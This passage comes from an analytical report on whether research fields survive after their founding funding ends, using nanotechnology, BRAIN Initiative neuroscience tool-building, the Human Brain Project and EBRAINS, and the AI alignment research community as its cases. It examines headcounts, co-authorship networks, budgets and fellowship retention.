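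Nanotechnology's co-authorship network is too large for the usual test of whether a giant component remains. The giant component formed when the field had only 1,460 authors, so a field with more than 200,000 papers a year could lose thousands of people and still have one. It would be more informative to measure whether investigators from the closed centres kept writing papers together, especially pairs from different disciplines, whom the centres had brought together. The centres closed at different times, so an evaluator could compare pairs whose centre had closed with pairs whose centre was still open.

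In *How interdisciplinary is nanotechnology?*, Porter and Youtie (2009) mapped the subjects of nanotechnology papers and of the works those papers cited. They found a core in materials science and extensive borrowing from other areas. This is evidence that "nanotechnology" was more than a shared name for separate work in physics and chemistry. However, they added that much of science had become similarly interdisciplinary, so nanotechnology was not unusual in this respect.

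Later studies also differ on the field's internal structure. Wang and colleagues describe one study that used citations between journals and found five subdomains, including electronics, materials and biotechnology. Another sorted the field's topics into four quite different clusters. Wang and colleagues see no consensus on how to divide the field. The keyword search that Muñoz-Écija and colleagues tested found nanotechnology papers in most of the groups on a citation map of all science. Nanotechnology looks more like a set of methods and materials that many citation communities use than a single community.

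### Growth led by China

The worldwide count is weak evidence of whether American researchers could manage without American funding. Between 2007 and 2017, the number of papers with at least one American author rose by 59%, while the world total rose by 120%, so the American share fell by more than a quarter. China published the most, followed by the United States and India. Some countries started with few papers. Saudi Arabia went from 58 to 3,496, and Malaysia from 176 to 3,020.

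China maintained or increased its nanotechnology funding while American funding declined, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite. In that sense the field continued on other money, but Chinese grants don't usually support researchers in the United States. A worldwide count could therefore hide a collapse in American nanotechnology research. Machine translation had the opposite problem, because counting only American institutions would have exaggerated the collapse.

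Counting only American papers creates other problems. A paper with American and Chinese authors counts for both countries, so collaboration with China may account for part of the American growth. The American share would have fallen even if Congress had kept every centre open, because so many other countries were entering the field. Wang and colleagues suggest that the slower American growth may reflect the decline in funding, but their data can't separate the effect of less funding from that of new competitors.

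Comparing nanotechnology with neighbouring subjects would help show whether the centres' closure caused the fall in the American share of papers. If the American share in the rest of chemistry and materials science also fell by a quarter over the same decade, the closure probably had little effect. If it fell by only a tenth, the closure becomes a more likely explanation, though the difference may also reflect Chinese agencies favouring nanotechnology over other subjects.

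### A field or a set of laboratories

Nanotechnology has not collapsed, but it is harder to decide whether it persists as a field or whether older disciplines have absorbed it. It still has an initiative, journals and a rising share of papers that use its prefix. But most of its papers appear in other disciplines' journals, those disciplines train its students, and many of its newest topics go by other names. On balance, absorption describes the research better. The claim is credible in this case because the papers can be counted in chemistry, optics and energy journals. The evidence is weakest on what happened to the researchers whose centres closed, which paper counts don't show.

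The National Academies' review reaches a similar judgement. It describes nanotechnology as "no longer an emerging scientific area" but more relevant than ever, and recommends that Congress renew the NNI as the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure, with federal agencies concentrating on renewing and expanding the shared laboratories. In April 2026 the National Science and Technology Council said the recommendations were under consideration. The White House had asked the committee to study infrastructure, so a recommendation to expand it was to be expected, but the argument fits the other evidence. A chemist who works on nanoparticles can apply for an ordinary chemistry grant, but no discipline is specifically responsible for maintaining a cleanroom that chemists, physicists and biologists all use.

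This is also why the National Academies consider the investment vulnerable, because no single agency or discipline will defend it alone. The infrastructure budget is already much more concentrated than the field's overall budget. In 2024 the Department of Energy, which runs five large nanoscale research centres, provided 65% of the infrastructure budget, and the concentration index was 0.46, twice that of nanotechnology as a whole. Under the 2026 request, the department's share would rise to 82% and the index to 0.68.

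## Neuroscience tool-building under a shrinking budget

Neuroscientists can often get their tools by mail, whereas researchers who need a cleanroom have to travel to one. For example, a calcium indicator is a protein that glows more brightly when a nerve cell is active. To use one, a laboratory needs only its gene, which arrives in a small tube. A probe with hundreds of electrodes for recording nerve cells fits in an envelope. Thousands of laboratories can therefore use a tool that a few dozen people designed, and can keep using it after those people have lost their jobs.

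In the United States, much of the money for building such tools has come from the BRAIN Initiative, an NIH programme that began in 2013. Its budget fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, partly recovered in 2026 and may fall again in 2027. The initiative still exists, so the funding has only partly ended.

### Builders and users

An evaluator has to count the people who design tools separately from the people who use them, because growth among the users can hide almost any loss of builders. In this invented case, a funder has cut its budget for tool-building:

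| | Last fully funded year | Five years after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| People who design tools | 60 | 20 |
| People who use them | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Both together | 1,560 | 4,520 |
| Papers that use the tools | 300 | 1,000 |
| New or improved tools released | 6 | 1 |

Two-thirds of the tool builders have left, and their field has come close to collapse. Because ordinary neuroscience has absorbed the tools, counting builders and users together would make the field appear to have almost tripled. The users may not notice the loss of builders for years, until they need a probe for a different species or software that runs on a newer computer.

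Some researchers are hard to place in either group. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) describes Nanthia Suthana's team, which records activity deep in the brain while people explore virtual environments or move around in the real world. In a small pilot study, the team also programmed implanted devices to recognise activity linked to traumatic memories and respond with stimulation. Suthana uses tools to study memory, but the programmed implant is arguably a new tool. It may be easier to classify papers than people, and to count a paper as tool-building if its main result is something other laboratories can use.

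A fall in the number of builders' grants could also be deliberate. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists reeling from past cuts advocate for more BRAIN Initiative funding*, Weizhe Hong, a neurobiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said the initiative began by paying scientists to make tools and brain atlases, which researchers who study circuits and behaviour can now use to make discoveries. On that view, moving money from builders to users is a sign of success, but the builders would still have to look for other support, even if the total budget had stayed the same.

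### The budget

Congress has paid for the initiative in two streams, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. The base allocation consists of line items in the budgets of ten NIH institutes and centres. The other stream came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a law of 2016 that fixed yearly amounts in advance for 2017 to 2026. With the 2026 amounts from the Society for Neuroscience, in SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill*, the figures in millions of dollars are:

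| Fiscal year | Base allocation | Cures Act | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 | – |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 | +10% |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 | −41% |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 | −20% |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 | +34% |
| 2027, if the base stays the same | 234 | 0 | 234 | −45% |

Congress halved the base allocation in 2023, but Cures Act money nearly tripled that year and raised the total budget to a record, so the total did not fall until 2024. From 2023 to 2026, the Cures Act supplied $908 million, while the base allocation came to $948 million less than if it had stayed at its 2022 level. Congress had designed the Cures money as a temporary supplement, but over those four years it mainly replaced lost base funding.

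Researchers could have known since 2016 that the Cures money would drop sharply in 2024, but not that Congress would leave base funding so low. Alice Luo Clayton, a former science adviser to the initiative, says in The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* that the end of the Cures funding was not a surprise. Some tool-builders may have made other plans before the cuts, so an evaluator should take the baseline from 2022 or earlier.

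The letter, which 150 organisations signed in spring 2026, asked for $468 million for 2027, the same as the 2022 base allocation and twice the present one. The increase would be 1.2 times the Cures money that is ending, but it would not replace that money with funding from another source, because Congress controls both streams.

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December 2026. The fiscal year began in October under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes negotiations as still under way. The House committee's bill contains no direct Cures Act funding, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. The bill would give the NIH as a whole $100 million more than in 2026, while the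 Senate has proposed a $500 million increase, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). The president had asked for an 11% cut.

An increase for the NIH may not reach the BRAIN Initiative, which is led jointly by the directors of the institutes for mental health and for neurological disorders and stroke. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) shows the mental health institute with the same budget as in 2026 and the neurological institute with 2.2% more. An unchanged total would replace the Cures money these institutes lost only if the 2026 figures include their shares of it. Even then, an institute could spend the replacement on something other than tools unless Congress assigned it to the initiative, so the figure to check in the final law is the initiative's base allocation.

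### The wider disruption of 2025

American neuroscientists had a second problem from 2025, when the government began to delay and terminate many kinds of research grants. This affected even people who had never had BRAIN money. Alabama Public Radio's *As funding falters, young brain scientists rethink careers in research* (2025) gives the example of Clara Zundel, a postdoctoral researcher who studies how pollution affects the developing brain. The NIH had delayed considering a grant that would have extended her funding, and many universities had frozen hiring. If she left research, it would be wrong to attribute her departure to BRAIN's shrinking budget.

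In 2025 the NIH also paid for more of its five-year grants in full at the start, rather than one year at a time as it normally does. Suppose an institute has $100 million for new grants that cost $500,000 a year each. If it pays for them all yearly, it can start 200. If it spends half the money on grants paid in full, it can start 100 paid yearly and 20 paid in full, which is 40% fewer on the same budget. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*, multiyear payments contributed to a 37% fall in the number of neuroscience grants awarded in 2025.

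Part of that fall should reverse, because an institute owes nothing in later years on grants it has already paid for in full. The 2026 law also bars the NIH from paying for more grants up front than it did in 2025. A count of new grants will therefore exaggerate the loss of research in 2025, though an applicant who was turned down that year may not have been able to wait for later funding.

The order of events helps to separate the two problems. The BRAIN Initiative announced its 40% cut in April 2024 and cancelled or ended several calls for proposals in May, about eight months before the change of government. An evaluator could compare new tool-builders with new neuroscientists on other NIH grants. In an invented case, the yearly number of people starting in each group, with 2023 set at 100, might be:

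| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool-builders | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Other new neuroscientists | 100 | 100 | 65 |

The builders are 40% below the comparison group in 2024 and 38% below it in 2025, so the initiative's own cut still has about the same effect, and the rest of the second year's fall comes from the wider disruption. Real data would be harder to interpret, because awards from the calls cancelled in May 2024 would often have started in 2025, and builders who then applied for ordinary grants would have made those grants harder for the comparison group to win.

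### Whether the builders stay

The initiative kept funding existing grants after the 2024 cut. A tool builder who won a five-year grant in September 2022 could have money until 2027, so retention among people already in the field would probably look high today. The cut should affect entry first, because the cancelled calls were for new work.

Later calls for applications give some idea of who can still get BRAIN funding. On 31 August 2026 the NIH announced an "Integrated BRAIN Circuits Program" for teams of three to six investigators, worth around $1 million a year. Applicants had 38 days to apply, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* tells agencies to allow at least 60 days for most calls where practicable.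 A group that has to agree on a joint project in 38 days will probably consist mostly of people who already know one another. Many repeated collaborations among the winners would therefore not prove that the community had held together on its own, so an evaluator should also count how many winners had never had a BRAIN grant before.

The NIH BRAIN Initiative lists training early-stage investigators among its priorities. But in The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*, Eve Marder, a biologist at Brandeis University, says colleagues are struggling to keep their laboratories open and training programmes for young researchers are eroding. She was describing neuroscience generally, and her remarks don't show how many tool builders have left.

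An evaluator should count engineers and physicists separately, because they supply skills that most neuroscience departments do not teach and many have well-paid alternatives in industry. The evaluator could take everyone with a doctorate in engineering, physics or computer science who published a tool paper with BRAIN funding in 2022, and check each year who still builds tools for neuroscience and who employs them. Someone who has moved to a company that makes brain implants still builds tools, but academic laboratories may lose the benefit of her work because the company may sell its tools at a high price or keep them for internal use.

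A permanent post doesn't guarantee that a researcher will keep building tools. A department may hire a physicist who has built a new microscope, then judge her mainly on what she discovers with it. If she stops building after getting tenure, the field has lost a tool-builder even though the university still employs her. The evaluator can check for this by looking at what tool-builders publish five years after they are hired.

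#### Finding other grants

If the field were self-sustaining, tool-builders could win grants in open competition. The NIH BRAIN Initiative suggests that applicants consider one such route, the agency's "parent announcements", which are standing calls not limited to the initiative's subjects. An evaluator could calculate what share of the people whose BRAIN grants ended in 2024 and 2025 had an ordinary NIH grant for tool-building within three years.

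The share may be low. Moriel Zelikowsky, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, told The Transmitter that the initiative existed for cutting-edge tools and risky questions that did not fit anywhere else in the NIH. An institute that studies a disease may well prefer a project on that disease to one on a better electrode. Biomedical engineers had similar trouble before the Whitaker Foundation began funding their field.

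The initiative's priorities have also changed. Its plan for the next ten years, published in November 2025, prioritizes combining its databases, developing treatments that act on particular circuits, understanding the human brain, and doing research that joins neuroscience with AI. Zelikowsky said that some proposals no longer fit the new priorities. Researchers who build tools for studying mice could lose support even if Congress restored the whole budget.

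#### Databases and meetings

For as long as anyone uses a database, somebody has to store the data, correct errors and keep the formats compatible. The initiative's large projects have produced nearly 12 petabytes of data in nine repositories, according to John Ngai, who directs the initiative's office, and he expects the total to reach exabytes (thousands of petabytes). Like nanotechnology's shared laboratories, these repositories have no single discipline to pay for them. An evaluator could count downloads to measure a repository's use, and count the curators and programmers with funding beyond the next two years to measure how secure its future is.

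Meetings are weaker evidence. Montojo, who leads the private Dana Foundation, attended the initiative's conference in Maryland in 2026, so the community still has a place to gather, but that conference belongs to the founding programme. The much larger annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, which expected about 20,000 people in 2025, draws mostly neuroscientists who don't build tools. Zundel skipped it that year to save money while she waited for news of her grant, so attendance there also reflects the wider disruption.

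Specialist journals present a similar problem. *Neurophotonics*, which began in 2014 and covers optical tools, will go on receiving papers from users who have adapted an existing microscope. The evaluator would need to count the papers that both introduce a new tool and come from groups without BRAIN money.

### Whether laboratories use the tools

Users leave more records than builders do, but the meaning of each record depends on the kind of tool.

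Laboratories usually get the gene for a calcium indicator as a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from a non-profit repository such as Addgene. They can then copy it themselves, so plasmid requests measure new adopters. If 500 laboratories order a plasmid one year and 100 others order it five years later, all 600 may be using it. Many laboratories instead buy the gene already packed into a virus that carries it into nerve cells. They have to order more when the virus runs out, so repeat orders for viruses measure continued use better than plasmid requests do.

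Orders for a tool can also fall because a better version has come out. An evaluator should add up orders for all versions of a calcium indicator before concluding that laboratories have abandoned it, and should note who made the latest one. If users are still switching to new versions, some builders must still be working.

#### Neuropixels probes

Neuropixels probes are a useful test case because they are physical objects with one main manufacturer, the research centre imec in Belgium. James Jun and colleagues introduced the first version in 2017. Its shank is 10 millimetres long and thinner than a human hair, with 960 recording sites, of which a researcher can use 384 at a time. The probe can record hundreds of nerve cells at once across several regions of a mouse's brain.

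Four private funders, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Allen Institute, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and Wellcome, put $5.5 million into developing the first version of this project. BRAIN Initiative grants contributed later, to newer versions. GCaMP6, one of the most widely used families of calcium indicators, also came from a Howard Hughes laboratory, in the year the initiative began. Excluding BRAIN money from the data would therefore still leave some of the best-known tool builders. That is good for the field, but it makes the spread of these tools poor evidence of what the initiative achieved as a founder. The initiative may have done more by funding the laboratories that adopted them.

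To measure use, an evaluator would ask the manufacturer how many laboratories order probes each year and how many of those have ordered before. If 500 laboratories ordered in 2021 and 350 of them ordered again in 2025, at least 70% were still users. The true share would be higher, since researchers can sometimes clean and reuse a probe. Citations of the 2017 paper would be less reliable, because users of later versions may cite only the papers that introduced those versions. The evaluator can combine the citations of all the versions, counting each citing paper once.

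Strong sales do not necessarily mean that the market can now support the builders. Suppose 900 laboratories each buy ten probes a year at $1,000 each, bringing the manufacturer $9 million. If it set aside a tenth for developing new versions, it would have $900,000, a little less than the initiative's new circuits programme offers in a year. Sales on that scale could keep an existing probe in production for a long time, but they would not pay for many people to design its successor. Raising the price would help the builders but drive away some of the users.

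Users also depend on free software, much of it written by small academic groups. A probe records the signals of many cells mixed together, and the software works out which signal came from which cell. If one of these groups lost its funding, probe sales might stay steady for years while its software gradually stopped working with new equipment. Tracking how many people have recently fixed errors in the software, and who pays them, would give an earlier warning than tracking sales.

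### Evaluations and timing

The BRAIN Initiative has received plenty of advice, but there has been little measurement of whether its field could last. External neuroscientists chaired the working groups behind its first two strategic reports, both of which looked ahead. The 2025 plan came out of an internal survey of about 100 people who work for the initiative in some capacity, followed by comments from outside researchers. In a November 2024 commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*, Hong and colleagues argued that the cuts had come just as the programme was having its greatest successes. Hong said the aim was to persuade Congress and the NIH to raise the budget. Their argument may be right, but they would benefit from a larger budget.

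An evaluation based on applicants who narrowly missed a grant would be harder here than if grants were awarded strictly by score. After peer review, the initiative's staff choose among the well-scored applications according to the programme's priorities, so an applicant with a slightly better score may lose to one whose project fits better. An evaluation could also match builders who would have applied to the calls cancelled in 2024 with builders in areas where the calls went ahead. However, the choice of which calls to cancel was not random, and the initiative may have kept those with the strongest fields.

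Because of publication lag, papers can provide only limited evidence of whether the field survived. Most papers from 2024 and 2025 report work that the initiative paid for before or during its record year. Even the papers of 2026 and 2027 will include much work from grants that the initiative continued to fund. Tool use lags further, because other laboratories adopt a tool only after its builders have published or shared it. A tool that began with a grant in 2020 might appear in a paper in 2024 and reach most of its users in 2028. User numbers could therefore keep rising until the end of the decade even if nobody had started building a new tool since 2024.

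The initiative has less money than in 2022, it offered fewer openings for new work after the 2024 cut, and the part of its budget with no end date is half what it was. As a result, fewer builders have probably entered the field. It is too early to tell whether those already in it will stay, because most of their grants have not run out yet. There is no evidence so far that laboratories have stopped using the tools.

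### The Human Brain Project and EBRAINS

The Human Brain Project, Europe's largest neuroscience programme, ended more cleanly. It ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and cost about €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million. Its first leader, Henry Markram, wanted to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's science and management. After mediation, the project changed its leadership and turned increasingly towards shared data and computing tools.

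Those tools became EBRAINS, which offers researchers brain atlases, data, simulation software and access to powerful computers. A non-profit association in Brussels coordinates EBRAINS, and its only job is to keep the infrastructure running. The BRAIN Initiative's nine repositories have no equivalent legal body.

The European Commission then gave EBRAINS a grant of €38 million for 2024 to 2026, or about €12.7 million a year. This is 31% of the EU's average annual funding for the whole project. The grant shows that the EU was willing to keep paying for part of the work, but it shouldn't be counted as a replacement ratio of 0.31, because the money comes from the same funder. Contributions from national governments and universities would be better evidence that EBRAINS could manage without EU money, especially if they paid for programmers and curators and not only for their own researchers to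 use the service.

Registered accounts would be weak evidence of use, since people can sign up once for a course and never return. Repeat visits and papers that rely on the data would be stronger evidence. But some of the resources are older than the Human Brain Project. Researchers in Jülich, Germany, had been mapping the human brain's cellular structure since the 1990s, and their atlas might have attracted users without the project.

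The project was a single consortium whose partners had contracts to work together, so tie survival is a particularly good test of whether they wanted to. The successor grant complicates the test because it pays some of the same people to continue. Suppose 1,000 pairs of researchers published together during the project. The successor grant supports both members of 200 pairs, and 160 of those pairs publish together again. Of the other 800 pairs, 120 do. Overall tie survival is 28%, but it is 15% among pairs without the new grant, and the 15% is a better guide to what would happen if the EU stopped paying. The earliest papers suitable for this test are from 2027, the fourth year after the project ended.

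## AI alignment: researchers, venues and degree programmes

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. While the field's founding funders are still supporting it, an evaluator can take baseline measurements and decide in advance which results would suggest that the field could survive without their money.

### Where the field's boundary lies

Alignment overlaps with AI safety, which covers serious harm from AI more generally. A safety researcher may study how to stop criminals from misusing a model or how to protect it from hackers, problems that can arise even when the model has the right aims. But researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) treats alignment as the wider term and divides it into safety and ethics. The ethics branch includes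 work on social bias in today's systems, which many alignment researchers would place outside their field.

Estimates of the number of AI safety researchers depend heavily on who is counted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent workers. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people whose papers at twelve conferences were about safety alone, sixteen times as many. They included anyone who co-wrote even one such paper between 2020 and 2025, while McAleese included only staff at organisations he recognised as working on safety, at one point in time.

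The total from McAleese's own list also varies widely depending on which categories are counted. Of its 604 technical staff, 126 work at organisations that he files under security, forecasting or evaluations (tests of what a model can do). Leaving them out reduces the total to 478. Also leaving out interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, reduces it to 356. That is clearly too low, because McAleese gives each organisation only one category, and all 40 of the safety researchers he lists at the AI company Anthropic are under interpretability. Adding his 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy to the full technical list brings the total to about 1,100.

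An evaluator should report both a narrow and a wide count. The field's labels are already changing, so later searches will need both old and new terms. The US AI Safety Institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute.

### Researchers and their employers

McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated from their websites how many people at each worked on safety. He had put the field at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022, and by his estimates the total had nearly tripled by September 2025. The curve he fitted to the technical figures grows by 21% a year.

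The people in his tables divide roughly as follows by type of employer, though a few organisations could go in more than one row.

| Employer | Technical staff | Share | Non-technical staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, independent researchers and others | 254 | 42% | 331 | 68% |
| Companies | 163 | 27% | 20 | 4% |
| Universities | 136 | 23% | 53 | 11% |
| Governments | 51 | 8% | 85 | 17% |
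| Total | 604 | 100% | 489 | 100% |

The people in the top row would be the most exposed if donors withdrew, since most nonprofits in the field rely on a few donors. The row includes 15 staff of Open Philanthropy, one of those donors. If the field were self-sustaining, the groups in the other three rows would keep growing without the donors and would take in many of the people from the top row who lost their jobs.

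The jobs in each of those rows are vulnerable in a different way. Of the 163 people at companies, 90 work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, which can easily afford them but can also move them to other work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reckoned that the people focused on safety at such companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. All but one of the government's technical staff work at the British institute, so a single ministerial decision could eliminate almost all of those jobs.

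The organisations are also young. By McAleese's dates, all but 11 of the active technical ones began in 2020 or later, which means few of them have had to replace a main funder. He lists three closures, all in 2024. One, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also appears in his second table as an advocacy organisation founded that year. Counting only technical organisations therefore treats the institute's change of work as a closure.

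McAleese published his estimates on a forum, where readers who worked in the field corrected some of them. A reader from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical safety staff at about 18, compared with McAleese's estimate of 10. The same reader pointed out that many people work on safety outside organisations that use the label, and that several Chinese groups were missing. Another reader, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work.

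The Leverhulme figure is also an example of how a change of method can look like growth. McAleese's 2022 count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, gave a conservative estimate of 5 for the same centre, based on its staff page. Comparing the two counts suggests fivefold growth in three years, although a researcher at the centre put the relevant number in 2025 at about 6. To measure real growth, an evaluator would have to apply the same rule to archived staff pages from both years.

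McAleese also notes that 45 people used "AI governance" as a Google Scholar keyword in 2022 and over 300 did by 2025. The increase probably reflects a real influx, but it happened while donors were paying for fellowships in AI governance.

### What happens to former fellows

Many people enter the field through a fellowship lasting a few months. MATS, one of the largest, places about 120 fellows at a time with about 100 mentors. It therefore relies on many established researchers, most of whom are presumably employed by other organisations. If those organisations lost funding, MATS could struggle to train people even if its own budget were intact.

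The programmes themselves report most of the results. According to MATS, 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. The figure is hard to compare with retention in other fields, because people who have left are less likely to answer a survey from their old fellowship. Suppose 120 of a programme's 300 alumni reply, and 114 of them still work in the field. The share is 95% among those who replied, but it could be from 38% to 98% among all 300. To narrow that range, the evaluator would need to find out whether the other 180 still work in the field.

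MATS received 123 replies to its 2025 survey. Of the 106 respondents in its breakdown by cohort, about 64% had published since the fellowship and about 46% had received further funding. Further funding had gone to 18 of 20 respondents in the fourth and fifth cohorts but only 7 of 33 in the eighth, whose members had had much less time to apply. Such funding suggests that an alumnus could manage without the founding funders if it came from a university or a government agency, but suggests the opposite if it came from one of those funders.

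The survey's employer figures aren't enough to settle this. They put 94% of the most recent group at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so the two categories must overlap almost completely. An evaluator needs to know who pays each salary. In a hypothetical example, 80 of 100 former fellows still work on alignment three years later, but 40 of them work at nonprofits that depend on the founders' donations. Retention is 80%, but only 40% of the original group have jobs that would clearly survive the loss of those donations. The second figure matters more, and a rise in it would be good evidence that the field was becoming self-sustaining.

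Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is a more independent source. Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that 11% had gone on to another fellowship. Some people may simply need six months to change career instead of three, but a second fellowship shouldn't count as a job in the field, because the same donors often pay for it. Clay also estimated that about 4.5% of fellows had joined leading AI companies outside their safety teams, but classified people quickly and by eye. The post doesn't establish what share of fellows still work in the field one, two or three years later.

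Even with a formal rule, some jobs are hard to classify. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) lists three former fellows who said they worked on making AI more capable. One described their job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. An evaluator could count this person as half an alignment researcher, but would have to treat everyone with a mixed job the same way.

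*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that placements are easy to count, but someone who looks like a success may soon burn out or end up in an unsuitable role. A follow-up after three years would detect many of these cases.

The fellowship's selection process offers a better comparison than a survey does. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort. MATS scored them, let about 600 through to the last stage and made about 120 offers. Each mentor's group ranked its applicants and put some on a waiting list. An evaluator could compare the last people to get offers with the first people on the waiting lists who did not. If most of the second group were also working on alignment by 2029, the field would be attracting people who can enter without this fellowship. The evaluator would have to check whether any of them had entered through another donor-funded programme.

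### Co-authorship between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, mostly general conferences on machine learning or language processing. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

They labelled a paper "pure safety" if all its matched keywords came from the safety list, "pure ethics" if all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They then labelled each author by combining the scores of that person's papers. The co-authorship network included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

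The other 78% had written one paper. Some were students who published for the first time in 2025 and will publish again, and others probably took part in a single project. An evaluator could separate the two groups by following everyone who first published in 2020 or 2021 and counting how many had a second paper within four years. Calculating that share now would give a baseline for the years after any withdrawal of funding.

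Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of the ties they counted joined two people on the same side, safety or ethics. If the two sides were about equal in size, about half of random ties would do so. Part of the difference comes from the method, because two people who wrote all their papers together automatically get the same label. But the preference for ties within one's own side is probably real, because people in safety could reach only 16.9% of those in ethics within five steps along the network, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels.

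Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who focus exclusively on one side, but this can't be right. Someone who has written only pure safety papers can't have written a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, yet about 17% of the ties cross the divide. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned some mixed authors to whichever side they leaned towards. By the stricter labels, 51% of the people in the network were mixed, so the researchers who publish repeatedly are less divided than the 83.1% suggests.

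The study also reports that the two sides depend on a few connecting authors. Of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors, 58.0% pass through the 1% of people with the most co-authors, and 88.1% pass through the top 5%. However, the shares are nearly as high when the labels are random:

| Share of safety–ethics routes through the top 5% of authors | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
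|---|---|---|---|
| All authors present | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 best-connected authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 best-connected authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Shuffling the labels keeps every tie and changes only who counts as safety or ethics. Since that makes so little difference, the reliance on a few people is mostly a feature of the whole network. Roytburg and Miller write that connections collapse much faster than in their random versions when the best-connected authors are removed, but in this table the real network holds up better than the rewired one. They also note that the top 1% carry no routes once 100 authors are removed, but the top 1% is only about 46 people, so the removal probably included all of them.

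Still, a network this dependent on its best-connected members could be vulnerable if a founding funder pays for many of them. On the funder-removal test, the field would look self-sustaining if most of the remaining authors were still in one giant component and the remaining pairs kept publishing together at the usual rate.

Alignment's ties to mainstream machine learning also matter, because that discipline would be the most likely to absorb the field if its donors left. A network built only from safety and ethics papers leaves out most mainstream researchers, so the evaluator should also count how many alignment researchers write papers with people who have never published on alignment.

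### Conferences, doctorates and permanent posts

The conference data suggest that safety research is already part of mainstream machine learning. Three of the twelve conferences specialise in safety or ethics: SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning), with 130 papers in the collection; AIES (AI, ethics and society), with 583; and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), with 890. Even if all of these papers were about safety, 44% of the safety papers would still have come from general conferences. The true share is probably far higher, because AIES and FAccT publish mostly on ethics.

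This is encouraging because registration fees and company sponsors pay for the big machine-learning conferences, and few of their reviewers depend on donors who fund alignment research. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has also given alignment its own track at its main conference. The track would be stronger evidence if its submissions grew as fast as those to the rest of the conference and came increasingly from groups with no money from the founding funders. Workshops are weaker evidence, because a few researchers can organise one for a single year and a donor may pay for the speakers' travel.

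Smaller venues are more vulnerable to a loss of funding. Roytburg and Miller wrote their paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which aims to bring the two sides together. McAleese lists the association as founded in 2024, with a staff of three. Alignment has no long-established journal, but the example of cognitive science suggests that having one would be weak evidence of the field's survival anyway.

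Few universities award degrees in alignment. Doctoral students usually work on it within computer science degrees, much as nanotechnologists train in chemistry or physics. In the United Kingdom, the public research funder has paid for doctoral centres in safe AI at King's College London and Imperial College London, and at the University of York. These centres also cover topics outside alignment, such as the safety of autonomous vehicles. They are evidence that governments will pay for training, but such centres admit a fixed number of yearly intakes and then must win new funding.

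Newcomers learn much of what they know about alignment from short courses and fellowships. In a self-sustaining field, more of this teaching would have moved into ordinary degrees, with lecturers on university salaries. The evaluator could count courses that have survived a change of lecturer and whose teachers are paid from the normal departmental budget.

Permanent posts matter most, and McAleese's list contains few. It has 17 active university groups with 136 people, but 13 are each built around a single named academic, and most of their other members are presumably students and postdocs on temporary funding. Universities have 23% of the field by headcount, but their share is much smaller if only permanent jobs count. Such groups can also close suddenly. New York University's Alignment Research Group, led by Sam Bowman, closed in 2024 after two years, and the Future of Humanity Institute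 at Oxford closed the same year after nearly two decades.

A job advertisement that names alignment or AI safety would be better evidence of the field's survival than the appointment of a machine-learning professor who happens to work on it. Some donors fund a new professor's research for the first few years, so an evaluator should check who funds the professor's group after five years.

### Research that databases miss

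Alignment researchers publish much of their work on company websites or on forums such as the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, which citation databases cover poorly. McAleese's headcount and Clay's study of fellows are both forum posts. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because these are not peer-reviewed. They acknowledge that their collection also lacks journal articles, company reports and some influential early work.

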